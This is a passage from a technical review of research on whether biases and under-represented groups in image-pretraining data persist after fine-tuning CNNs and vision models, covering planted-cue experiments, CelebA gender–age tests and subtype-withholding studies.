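Most of these networks learned from labels, so the size of each class directly affected the loss. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels. SimCLR, a common method, makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping it, and trains the network to give them similar features and to give different images dissimilar ones. Common kinds of image still supply more of the training examples, but without class labels in the loss, one might expect self-supervised features to suffer less from imbalance.

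In *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data*, Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026) pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT in several ways and transferred each network to 11 other datasets. Two of their methods combine a classification loss adjusted for class frequency with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Average accuracy on the target datasets was as follows.

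| Pretraining on ImageNet-LT | Fixed features | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labels, ordinary loss | 64.2% | 76.3% |
| No labels (SimCLR) | 56.4% | 79.6% |
| Labels, contrastive loss with partial balancing | 68.7% | 83.8% |
| Labels, contrastive loss with full balancing | 69.1% | 84.5% |

SimCLR was 7.8 points worse than ordinary supervised pretraining with fixed features but 3.3 points better after full fine-tuning. The change was larger on a dataset of bird species, where SimCLR scored 24.6% against 49.2% for supervised pretraining with fixed features, and 67.2% against 57.7% after full fine-tuning. A ranking based on fixed features can therefore be a poor guide to how networks compare after full fine-tuning.

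These figures do not show which method is more sensitive to imbalance, because every network was pretrained on the same long-tailed data. To measure sensitivity, researchers would need to pretrain each network again on a balanced dataset of the same size and compare how much accuracy each method loses with long-tailed pretraining.

The last two rows of the table come closer to isolating the effect of class size. In the partially balanced loss, each class still contributes in proportion to its number of images. Jeong and colleagues proved that this keeps equal angles between classes, the best arrangement for balanced data, from being the optimum. They made it the optimum again by averaging the loss within each class before averaging across classes. The change improved transfer by 0.4 points with fixed features and 0.7 points with full fine-tuning. These gains are modest, and an average over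 whole datasets cannot show whether groups that were rare in pretraining benefited.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a weight unchanged

Poor or misleading features would matter less if fine-tuning always corrected them. Salman and colleagues use a linear classifier to show why it may not. The classifier multiplies an input image *x* by a weight vector *w* and converts the resulting score to a probability with the logistic function σ. If *y* is the label, 0 or 1, a step of gradient descent with step size η is

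*w* ← *w* − η(σ(*w*·*x*) − *y*)*x*.

The expression in brackets is a single number, so every update is a multiple of a target image. After any number of steps on *n* target images, the weights are

*w*_final = *w*_source + *c*₁*x*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ

for some numbers *c*₁ to *c*ₙ. Now take a direction *v* at right angles to every target image, so that *v*·*x*ᵢ = 0 for each of them. All the added terms vanish, and *w*_final·*v* = *w*_source·*v*. However long the fine-tuning lasts, the classifier responds to a change in direction *v* exactly as it did before. Such directions always exist if there are fewer target images than numbers in each image.

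A three-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose that each image is three numbers, the third of which measures an irrelevant cue, and that pretraining on data with a spurious correlation produced the weights (1, 0, 2). The target data are two images without the cue, (1, 1, 0) with label 1 and (1, −1, 0) with label 0. To keep the numbers round, the loss is half the squared difference between score and label, and its updates are also multiples of the images.

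The pretrained classifier gives both images a score of 1, so it is right about the first and off by 1 on the second. With a step size of 0.5, one step changes the weights to

(1, 0, 2) − 0.5 × 1 × (1, −1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5, 2).

Both target images now have the correct score, so training stops. If training starts from (0, 0, 0) instead, one step gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The two classifiers give the same scores on all the target data but different scores on a new image that contains the cue.

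| Image | Correct label | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (1, 1, 0), target data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0), target data | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1), new image | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A developer who tested only on images without the cue would find no difference between the fine-tuned classifier and the one trained from scratch.

If the new image is added to the target data with its correct label, the third weight is no longer guaranteed to persist, because the three images together span all three dimensions. When gradient descent starts again from the pretrained weights, with steps of size 0.1 on the summed loss, the third weight falls from 2 to 0.2 in 45 steps. If the added image contains the cue at a strength of only 0.1, the same fall takes about 4,600 steps. Brief fine-tuning can therefore leave a bias in place even when the target data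 contain the evidence needed to correct it.

The weight in the example is too large, but under-representation may instead leave a useful weight too small. Suppose the third number measures a sign of disease found only in group B, and pretraining left its weight at zero because B was rare. If no target image shows the sign, the weight stays at zero under both fine-tuning and training from scratch. If some target images show it, both methods can learn it. In this linear model, pretraining can therefore do lasting harm by teaching a false association, but if it merely fails to learn about a group, the classifier is no worse off in that direction than one that started from zero.

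### What the linear model leaves out

Deep networks differ from the linear model because they transfer features, so a bias can survive inside a feature even after the last layer is replaced. Suppose one feature equals an object's shape score plus twice the strength of a cue. If the cue never appears in the target data, the feature measures shape perfectly there, and training will tend to give it weight in the new last layer. The cue will still change the prediction when it appears later. Failing to learn about a group can also do more harm in a deep network than in the linear model. If the features are fixed, a network that never learned to detect group B's sign of disease cannot learn to do so from the target data, though a network trained from scratch might.

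The argument about missing directions is much weaker for full fine-tuning. A linear classifier for a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 weights, so a few thousand target images leave most directions untouched. A three-by-three kernel in the first layer of a CNN has only 27 weights for a colour image. Its updates are combinations of the image patches it is applied to, and a single photograph supplies about 50,000 patches, which normally span all 27 directions. Deeper in the network, if a feature is zero for every target image, the weights that use it receive no gradient from the loss. But changes in earlier layers may make the feature active again.

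The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step, including those in directions that the target data lack. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0001, it would reduce such a weight by about 10% over 10,000 steps. AdamW scales each weight's step separately, so its updates need not be combinations of the target images. The linear model therefore explains how a bias can persist but cannot predict how much will persist in a CNN, so Salman and colleagues then planted biases in pretraining data and measured the result.

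### Constraints from the base model

A fine-tuned model can lose a property of its source model and still be limited by it. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied this for fairness requirements. They describe the source model as a weighted sum of features and treat fine-tuning as fixed-feature transfer, which keeps the features and replaces their weights with a new vector *r*.

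Suppose that the base model's developer limits how much its average output can change with a sensitive attribute, and let ε_p be that limit. Let ε_v be the corresponding figure for the fine-tuned model. The second developer has a separate requirement concerning another attribute, with a limit of η_v. Under the paper's assumptions,

(ε_v/ε_p) × *C*₅ ≤ ‖*r*‖ ≤ η_v × *C*₆.

If the second developer undoes the first requirement, ε_v rises, and so does the minimum length of *r*. A longer *r* may require a larger η_v, which would loosen the second developer's own requirement. The inequality suggests a trade-off but doesn't give its size, because *C*₅ and *C*₆ depend on the features and weights.

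Hopkins and colleagues looked for this trade-off by training more than 10,000 ResNet-18 models on Waterbirds, with the background as the sensitive attribute. They trained the base models with a fairness penalty of varying strength, then retrained only the last layer with a second penalty. The penalties targeted differences between backgrounds in the rate of positive predictions, in false positive rates, or in both false and true positive rates.

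The stronger the penalty on the base model, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness that fine-tuning could reach. The type of penalty on the base model also mattered more than the type used in fine-tuning. Both stages drew on the same mix of images, so a shift in the data does not explain the result. However, the researchers varied a penalty in the loss and did not change the composition of the pretraining data. Their experiment shows that a choice made before fine-tuning can limit what a new last layer can achieve. Testing whether under-representation of a group has a similar effect would require changing that group's share of the pretraining data.

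## Experiments that plant a bias in the pretraining data

To test whether a bias survives fine-tuning, Salman and colleagues planted one in the pretraining data. They made two versions of a dataset, one with an artificial association and one without, pretrained the same network on each, and fine-tuned both networks on identical target data. A consistent difference between the two fine-tuned models must come from the pretraining data. The researchers called the effect bias transfer. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) had investigated a "bias transfer hypothesis" in language models earlier the same year.

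### A yellow square on some of the dogs

The technique comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and relabels those images as one class. The trained network behaves normally except on images with the pattern, which it assigns to the attacker's class. Salman and colleagues used a milder version in which they added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs without changing the labels. Every label was still correct, but the square now predicted "dog". Dogs account for 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so marking a tenth of the dogs alters only about 1.2% of the images.

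They pretrained one ResNet-18 on the marked dataset and another on ordinary ImageNet. They then fine-tuned both on a range of target datasets, none of which contained the square. To measure how much the square still mattered, they added it to test images and calculated the attack success rate (ASR),

ASR = P(*C*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *y* | *C*(*x*) = *y*),

where *C* is the classifier, *T* adds the square to an image *x*, and *y* is the correct label. This is the share of correct predictions that the square overturns. If a classifier gets 8,000 test images right and adding the square makes 1,200 of them wrong, the ASR is 15%.

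Some of those errors have nothing to do with pretraining, because the square also hides part of the picture. The ASR of the network pretrained on ordinary ImageNet measures how often this happens. If it were 5% in this invented example, the planted association would account for the other 10 percentage points.

The ASR does not depend on which wrong class the classifier chooses. This suits target tasks such as telling aircraft types apart, where "dog" is not a possible answer. The square can still change the features, and the new last layer may then map them to the wrong aircraft type.

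### Fixed features and full fine-tuning

With fixed features, the square turned more correct predictions into wrong ones in the models pretrained on marked images, across the target datasets. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Salman and colleagues chart these rates with error bars from five random trials.

Salman and colleagues then varied how many dog images had the square during pretraining. The source model became more sensitive to the square as the number rose. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the bias transferred even when few pretraining images had the square, but adding the square to more images did not reliably increase the transfer. They do not specify in the text which form of fine-tuning they used for this comparison.

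They interpret the result as evidence that the strength of the correlation in pretraining does not affect the final model's sensitivity. This goes a little too far, because the experiment changed how often the network encountered the association but not how reliable it was. Only dogs ever had the square, so the square predicted "dog" with certainty at every frequency. The result does show that a developer could not have ranked these fine-tuned models by measuring the bias of their source models.

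In the results above, the target data contained no evidence against the association. In a further experiment, Salman and colleagues added the square to target images at random, evenly across the classes, so that relying on it would cause errors during fine-tuning. This corrected the bias with full fine-tuning, but some of it remained when the pretrained features were kept fixed.

Whether a new last layer can fully remove the cue's influence depends on the other features. In the earlier example, one feature equalled a shape score plus twice the cue. If a second feature measures the cue alone, the last layer can subtract twice that feature from the mixed one and recover the shape score exactly. If no other feature carries the cue, the layer can only give the mixed feature less weight, which also discards information about shape. Full fine-tuning can change the mixed feature itself.

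*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer is responsible for a network's reliance on a misleading cue, which is another reason not to expect too much from replacing one layer. Earlier blocks of layers typically help encode the cue, while later blocks lose information about the real content of the image.

Two other studies are consistent with the success of full fine-tuning on balanced target data. Cohen-Wang et al. (2025), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You*, found that fine-tuning on a very small dataset without the bias can produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, diverse but biased one. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic than Salman and colleagues about correcting inherited bias with fine-tuning.

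All of these marker experiments used ResNet-18. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues repeated the basic test with several other standard architectures, using CIFAR-10 without the square as the target data. With fixed features, the bias transferred in all of them. With full fine-tuning, every other architecture seemed more resistant than ResNet-18, so the main results for full fine-tuning may overstate the effect in other architectures. Because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, the check also does not show how the other architectures behave when the target dataset is small, which is when developers most need pretraining.

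### People, gender and age

A yellow square is an unusual cue because it is small, always looks the same and is unrelated to the objects in the picture. Salman and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with cues that occur naturally in photographs.

For the first, they built a source dataset of cats and dogs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and chose the images so that people appeared with dogs but not with cats. A comparison dataset contained no people. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and fine-tuned both models on 485 new images of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people. The model from the biased source remained highly sensitive to people in the test images, under both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning.

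Salman and colleagues' main text describes the dogs in this experiment as always appearing with people, but a table in their appendix lists 4,000 dogs with people and 1,000 without, and 1,000 cats with people and 4,000 without. The same four numbers appear in the table for the next experiment, so this may be a copying error. The comparison dataset is listed as 1,000 cats and 100 dogs. If that is correct, the two source datasets also differed in size and class balance, not only in the presence of people, and the result is weaker evidence about the effect of the correlation alone.

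The second experiment is cleaner. The task was to classify CelebA faces as young or old, and the misleading cue was gender. The researchers used the following numbers of images.

| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Source, gender correlated with age | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Source, balanced | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
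| Target, 20% men | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Target, 50% men | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

In the correlated source dataset, a network could reach 80% accuracy by predicting "old" for every man and "young" for every woman. In each of the three target datasets, gender does not predict age.

After fine-tuning on women only, models from the correlated source were still more likely to call men old and women young. Adding men to the target data did not solve the problem. For all three target datasets, and with both forms of fine-tuning, the model from the correlated source was more sensitive to gender than the model from the balanced source. (The caption of one chart in the main text gives its target data as half men, while the appendix identifies them as the set with 20% men. The appendix covers both sets and reports the same conclusion for each.)

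Full fine-tuning on balanced data therefore removed the yellow square's influence but only reduced gender's. One possible reason is that features that help estimate age, such as hair or skin texture, also differ between men and women, so a network cannot drop everything related to gender without losing accuracy on age. Salman and colleagues did not test this explanation. The two experiments also used different datasets and training settings, so the contrast may come more from the length or strength of fine-tuning than from the kind of cue.

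### Cues from ordinary ImageNet

In a third set of experiments, Salman and colleagues looked for associations that an ordinary ImageNet network already has, rather than planting new ones. Overlaying a round yellow shape on ImageNet photographs shifted the network's predictions towards "tennis ball", and overlaying a chain-like pattern shifted them towards "chainlink fence".

They then adapted an ImageNet network to CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and added the same overlays to the CIFAR-10 test images. These images are split evenly among ten classes, so an accurate classifier would choose each class about 10% of the time. The adapted models heavily favoured particular classes, whether the ImageNet features were kept fixed or the whole network was fine-tuned. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread their answers almost evenly. The appendix reports the same contrast for a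 picture of a hat on CIFAR-10, and for the fence or tennis-ball overlays on datasets of birds, flowers, food, aircraft and scenes.

These results make it more plausible that bias transfer happens outside artificial datasets, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. A pretrained network differs from one trained from scratch in everything that pretraining provides, including training on over a million photographs. To attribute the tennis-ball effect to ImageNet's tennis balls, researchers would have to remove that class, pretrain again and check whether the effect disappears. The cue is also valid in ImageNet, where a round yellow object often is a tennis ball, and becomes misleading only in a new task where it has no useful meaning.

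Pretraining can also make a network less dependent on an irrelevant cue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained ResNet-18 to separate dogs from cats using images in which such a cue also predicted the label. The network relied on the cue when it started from random weights, but relied more on the animals when it started from ImageNet weights, probably because ImageNet contains many dogs and cats and the network already had features for them. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that a small vision transformer depended slightly less on position within the image after fine-tuning than after training from scratch, although each model was trained only once.

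### Correlation compared with rarity

The marker and CelebA experiments give strong evidence that pretraining data can cause a bias in a fine-tuned model. In each experiment, the researchers changed only the association in the source dataset and kept the architecture, training procedure and target data the same. The result also agrees with the linear model described earlier, in which fine-tuning leaves a weight unchanged if its input feature is absent from the target data.

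These experiments did not, however, make a group rare. Men supply half of the images in both CelebA source datasets, so men's share cannot explain the difference between the resulting models. In the marker experiment, the yellow square is an added pattern, and the ASR measures how strongly predictions depend on it. Neither experiment tests whether a network that has seen few images of a group makes more errors on that group after fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' terms, both experiments concern dependence on an attribute, whereas under-representation mainly concerns uneven performance.

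The distinction is less sharp if groups combine the label with the attribute, as they do in Waterbirds. Young men and old women each make up 25% of the balanced source dataset but 10% of the correlated one. This change also makes gender a good predictor of age, so if the fine-tuned model misjudges young men, the source model may have seen too few of them, or it may have learned to treat being male as a sign of being old.

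Pretraining on a composition that Salman and colleagues used for one of their target datasets would separate these explanations. It has 1,000 men and 4,000 women in each age class, so men are rare but gender does not predict age. Comparing a network pretrained on it with one pretrained on the balanced dataset, after fine-tuning both on identical balanced data, would show whether rarity alone leaves a lasting difference. Both source datasets would have 10,000 images, but the first would include 2,000 men and the balanced one 5,000, so a further run would be needed to separate the effect of a small share from that of a small count.

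### Vision studies of 2025 and 2026

The lack of a trend with the marker's frequency raised doubts about whether one can predict a fine-tuned model's bias from its source model. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten CLIP models, which are networks that learn to match images with captions. They chose models with similar general performance but different amounts of social bias. They froze each one and trained a small network to connect it to a frozen language model, so that together they could answer questions about images and write captions. Across 28 combinations of bias measures and attributes such as gender and skin tone, no correlation between bias before and after this training was statistically significant, including the strongest, at 0.61.

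That is weak evidence against bias transfer. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Its models also differed in architecture, dataset size and length of training, and nobody had altered the pretraining data to change a particular bias. Ramos and colleagues suggest that adapting to the same language model made the systems alike. The average similarity between the systems' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994. An ordinary image classifier does not have to match a fixed language model, so this explanation may not apply to CNNs.

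A study of chest X-rays appears to show the opposite, a bias that full fine-tuning barely changes. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined an ImageNet-pretrained transformer. One of its attention heads, components that select which parts of an image to draw on, focused on text in the corner of the X-ray in 123 of 200 images. After 15 epochs of full fine-tuning, it still did so in 121 of those 123.

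However, Muhumuza and Kalenzi explain that the text was correlated with disease in the fine-tuning data, so training did not penalise the network for using it. The experiment also leaves unclear whether the head affects diagnoses. In a separate classifier built on the same kind of transformer, disabling the head changed 4.9% of predictions on the images where it had focused on text and 5.2% on the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the figures would look much the same if the classifier made little use of the text. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern of attention persisted, but does not establish that biased behaviour persisted.

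Early training may also be able to give a network lasting protection against bias. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) trained a small CNN to name shapes whose texture usually matched the shape. After ordinary training, the network was right 89.4% of the time when texture and shape agreed and 5.6% when they conflicted. When training began with random textures, the figures were 87.7% and 81.2%. The task stayed the same throughout, so this is evidence about the order of training data and only indirectly about transfer.

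*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) proposes a method that relies on the same kind of persistence. The method pretrains a network on computer-generated images with balanced groups, freezes the features, and retrains only the last layer on real, biased data. Full fine-tuning on that data might bring the bias back.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, came closer to varying a group's share of the pretraining data. They generated two sets of synthetic lung scans for detecting COVID-19. One had 40,000 images divided equally among 20 combinations of sex, age group and diagnosis. The other had 58,499 images in the same proportions as the real data. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each set, starting from ImageNet weights, then fine-tuned them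 on 1% to 100% of the real training scans.

They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance, and averaged it over ten groups defined by sex and age. Networks pretrained on the balanced set scored about 0.12 higher than the others, however much real data they received. With only 585 real scans, the network pretrained on the balanced set scored 0.52 on its worst group, compared with 0.17 for a network trained directly on all 58,499.

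Demographic balance may not be the cause, because the balanced set also had equal numbers of the two diagnoses and was smaller than the other set. Its age groups may not have been balanced in practice. A separate classifier, run on other images from the same generator, identified the intended age group only 33% to 37% of the time, against 20% by chance.

The gap may have persisted partly because Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned the networks at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate. Even after fine-tuning on all the real scans, the networks pretrained on the unbalanced synthetic set did worse than the network trained directly on those scans. Fine-tuning apparently did not undo the general drawbacks of synthetic pretraining, so it is not surprising that differences between the two synthetic sets also survived. Repeating the comparison with equal set sizes, the same mix of diagnoses and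 a higher learning rate would show how much of the 0.12 gap comes from the shares of the demographic groups.

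## Experiments that withhold a group from pretraining and then correct for it

Salman and colleagues changed what a cue predicted in the pretraining data, but they never made a group rare. Wang and Russakovsky came closer to doing so in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They studied spurious correlations and under-representation separately, and asked in each case how much a developer must change the target data to make up for a biased source model. Few image studies have tried this. The 2026 review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes research on bias transfer as mostly about language and names only Salman and colleagues as an exception in computer vision.

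Wang and Russakovsky used ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, in all their experiments. They fine-tuned every layer, so they regard their results as an upper bound on what fine-tuning can do. They trained every model five times and chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest loss on held-out validation images.

### A source model trained to recognise gender

To study spurious correlation, they pretrained one network to classify the people in CelebA photographs as men or women. They pretrained three comparison networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 CelebA images to recognise one of 11 other attributes, and measured bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men.

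For four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags), the gender-trained network led to a larger difference than the most biased comparison network. The source models differed in the labels they had learned, so this experiment tests the effect of features learned from gender labels. It does not test the effect of a pretraining dataset in which one gender is rare.

Wang and Russakovsky then looked for what set the four attributes apart. One factor was how strongly the attribute correlated with gender in the target data. They measured this as the proportion of women among the people with the attribute:

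correlation level = *N*(women with the attribute) / [*N*(women with the attribute) + *N*(men with the attribute)].

If the dataset has equal numbers of men and women, 50% means no correlation between gender and the attribute. At 80%, four in five people with the attribute are women. Gender then helps to predict the label, so fine-tuning is less likely to discard the gender features.

Salience, or how easily a network learns the attribute compared with gender, also mattered. To measure it, the researchers trained a network on images in which the attribute and gender always coincided, so it could use either to get every answer right. They then tested it on equal numbers of images from all four combinations of attribute and gender. If the network's scores separated men from women better than they separated people with and without the attribute, gender was more salient. By this measure, eyeglasses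 are easy to learn and a slightly open mouth is harder.

They estimated both effects with a regression on 22 observations, using each of the 11 attributes at its natural correlation level and again at 80%. The gender-trained source model did more harm when the attribute correlated strongly with gender (coefficient 2.19, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and also when gender was easier to learn than the attribute (1.30, interval 0.27 to 2.34). The intervals exclude zero but are wide, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

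The effect of pretraining also depended on the number of target images. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on 16 images, repeatedly doubled the number up to 8,192, and then used all of the roughly 130,000 images. For earrings, the gender-trained network and a comparison network had similar false positive rate differences from about 512 images. Earrings therefore only just belong among the four affected attributes, which the researchers had identified using 1,024 images. For eye bags, which are harder to learn and more strongly correlated with gender, the two networks' differences became similar at about 4,096 images.

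More fine-tuning data did not always help. In a similar experiment, Wang and Russakovsky pretrained one network to recognise gender and another to recognise outdoor parks, then fine-tuned both on COCO images in which the objects strongly predicted the person's gender. They measured how much each network's predictions exaggerated the correlations in the training data. The gap between the two networks on this measure grew when the number of fine-tuning images rose from 1,000 to 10,000. They suggest that the data were so skewed that relying on gender remained useful. Adding images with the same skew does not change the proportion of counterexamples.

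### Changing the correlation in the target data

A developer can change the skew of the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with several ordinary source models, including one pretrained with MoCo, a self-supervised method similar to SimCLR. They held the correlation level of the test data at 20% or 80% and varied the level in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%, either by selecting different images or by giving the existing images different weights in the loss. The table shows results for eye bags, using MoCo and 1,024 fine-tuning images. In the test data, 20% of the people with eye bags were women. A negative difference means more false positives among men.

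| Correlation level in fine-tuning data | AUC, different images | False positive rate difference | AUC, reweighted images | False positive rate difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% with different images cut the difference by about two fifths and left the AUC almost unchanged. Reweighting gave part of that improvement without new images. Fine-tuning on only 128 images required larger changes. The results on COCO were less regular, but some were just as favourable. For a network pretrained on photographs of places and fine-tuned to recognise chairs, moving from 20% to 40% shrank the difference from −0.024 to −0.002 and left the AUC at 0.84.

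The drop in AUC at 40% may be partly due to the choice of test data. Eye bags were still more common among men in that data, so a network that used gender had an advantage.

This experiment shows that a developer can reduce the bias of the finished classifier, but not how much of that bias came from pretraining. The network also learned to associate eye bags with men from the fine-tuning data at 20%. Much of the improvement may have come from removing a bias that the fine-tuning data would otherwise have introduced.

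### A subtype that the source model never learned

Wang and Russakovsky were concerned with the under-representation of objects that look different in different places. Soap, for example, comes in bars and in pump bottles, and a network that has learned only about pump bottles may fail to recognise a bar. They simulated this with pairs of CelebA attributes, such as blond and brown hair, which they treated as subtypes of one target class, "light hair". One source model had learned to recognise only blond hair and the other only brown hair. They fine-tuned both to recognise light hair, then compared their AUCs on brown hair. The difference measures how much performance is lost by starting from the model that had not learned brown hair. They compared two models on one subtype, rather than two subtypes in one model, because one subtype may be harder to recognise than the other.

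Across 12 pairs of attributes, the average penalty was 0.124 ± 0.023 with 128 fine-tuning images and 0.036 ± 0.007 with 1,024. Full fine-tuning therefore did not erase the source model's weakness, even though the missing subtype made up half of the positive examples (the images that belong to the target class) in both cases.

Wang and Russakovsky describe the weaker source model as one that has not seen the subtype before, but their supplement suggests that they withheld only the subtype's labels. They trained both source models on FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race, each for a different attribute. FairFace has no labels for attributes such as hair colour, so they generated them with a classifier trained on CelebA. The supplement does not mention removing any images. If they removed none, the training data for the blond-hair model included people with brown hair,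 labelled "not blond".

This is quite different from under-representation, where a group has few images but they are correctly labelled. The weaker model may have seen many images of the missing subtype without being trained to group them with the target class. The other model had been trained, using labels derived from the target dataset, to recognise the same subtype that the researchers used to compare the two. The difference of 0.124 therefore reflects what each source model had learned to recognise. It does not show what would have happened if brown-haired faces had been correctly labelled and made up 5% of the light-haired faces.

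The supplement also reports results for different shares of the missing subtype among the positive examples during fine-tuning. Averaging its figures over the 12 pairs gives the following drops in AUC.

| Missing subtype's share of positive examples | 128 images | 1,024 images |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

With eight times as many images, the performance drop from withholding the subtype shrank by more than two thirds when the subtype made up at least half of the positives, but hardly changed on average when it made up 10%. At 10%, the drop doubled from 0.07 to 0.14 in the four pairs whose missing subtype was harder to learn than the other one, and shrank in the remaining eight. Four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, especially as the 0.07 has an uncertainty of ±0.09.

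Wang and Russakovsky tested a correction on fine-tuning data in which the missing subtype made up 10% of the positives. They raised its share to 30% for the weaker source model and checked whether that model recognised the subtype as well as the other model did with 10%. It did in 6 of the 12 pairs with 128 images and in 8 of the 12 with 1,024. Changing a small target dataset this way is much easier than assembling a new pretraining dataset, but it was not enough in a third to a half of the cases. Tripling the subtype's share also tripled its count, so the result does not separate the effect of a larger share from that of more examples.

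Where the correction worked, it compensated for the source model's weakness without removing it. The weaker model received three times as many examples of the missing subtype as the model it had to match. When both models received the same data, split evenly between the subtypes, the gap with 128 images was still 0.124.

### Household objects

Wang and Russakovsky also tested whether the correction works on photographs of real objects. They chose 15 objects that appear in both COCO, whose images come mostly from richer countries, and Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household items from homes around the world. They fine-tuned networks on 128 images, 90% from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street, and tested them on Dollar Street. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

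| Pretraining dataset | Dollar Street's share of fine-tuning images | Accuracy on Dollar Street |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 10% | 8.4% |
| GeoDE | 10% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet | 20% | 21.7% |

Pretraining on GeoDE, a dataset designed to be geographically diverse, raised accuracy by 4.7 points. Doubling Dollar Street's share of the fine-tuning images raised it by 13.3 points, even though this replaced only about 13 COCO images, fewer than one per object.

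These accuracies are very low. With only 15 possible labels, five random guesses would include the right one 33% of the time. The networks presumably had more labels to choose from, but the paper does not give the number. With all 80 of COCO's object labels, five random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time, only slightly below the first result in the table. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about networks accurate enough to be useful.

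The two pretraining datasets also differ in much more than geography. *GeoDE* (2023) describes a crowd-sourced collection of 61,940 images, roughly balanced across 40 object categories and six regions. ImageNet has far more images and many more classes; Wang and Russakovsky list 200 of those classes. GeoDE's pictures of everyday objects may resemble Dollar Street's in subject and framing, wherever people took them. To isolate geography, researchers could pretrain on two GeoDE samples of the same size, with the same objects, one from all six regions and one from only a few.

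### Frozen layers or missing counterexamples

Salman and colleagues found that inherited bias can persist even when the target data are balanced. Wang and Russakovsky think this result is less optimistic probably because Salman and colleagues froze layers of their networks. Freezing cannot be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues also used full fine-tuning, and the yellow square and the presence of people still influenced those models.

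A simpler explanation for those cases is that the target data contained no counterexamples. No target image included the square or a person, so relying on either caused no errors for gradient descent to correct during fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky's target data did include counterexamples. Even at a correlation level of 20%, a fifth of the people with eye bags were women, and a network that relied on gender alone would have misclassified them.

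When Salman and colleagues added the square to target images at random, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but fixed-feature transfer did not remove it completely. This supports both explanations. Counterexamples penalize reliance on a biased feature during training, but training can change the feature only if the layers that compute it are not frozen.

Neither explanation accounts for the experiment on age and gender, in which some of the bias remained after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced images. Ramos and colleagues summarise Wang and Russakovsky's work as showing that pretraining bias matters only if the fine-tuning data are scarce or biased. Unless 10,000 images count as scarce, that experiment is evidence against this as a general rule.

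The choice of task may explain the remaining disagreement. Wang and Russakovsky used only attributes that look the same in men and women, and give "young" as an example of one that does not. Salman and colleagues trained their networks to tell young faces from old ones. If the signs of age differ between men and women, a network may need some information about gender to judge age well, so even balanced data would not lead it to discard its gender features.

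The amount of training and the architecture may also matter. Fine-tuning on 10,000 images takes only about 200 steps with the batch size and number of epochs that Salman and colleagues list for CelebA. They also used ResNet-18, which seemed less resistant to the yellow square under full fine-tuning than the other architectures they tried. Repeating the age experiment with ResNet-50 and longer fine-tuning would show whether these differences matter.

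The studies conflict partly because they judged success differently. Salman and colleagues asked whether a biased source model left any detectable difference, while Wang and Russakovsky asked whether a developer could greatly reduce bias without losing much accuracy. Shrinking a false positive rate difference from −0.46 to −0.27 is a success by the second standard, but a large bias remains.

*SWiFT* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning on balanced data made classifiers fairer on some datasets but sometimes left them less fair than the original pretrained model, possibly because the networks overfitted to biased features they had already learned. Fine-tuning only the last layer generally gave higher AUC and lower bias, but it did poorly in some cases. The paper suggests that this method needs features that capture the relevant content and keep it separate from the bias.

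### Retraining only the last layer

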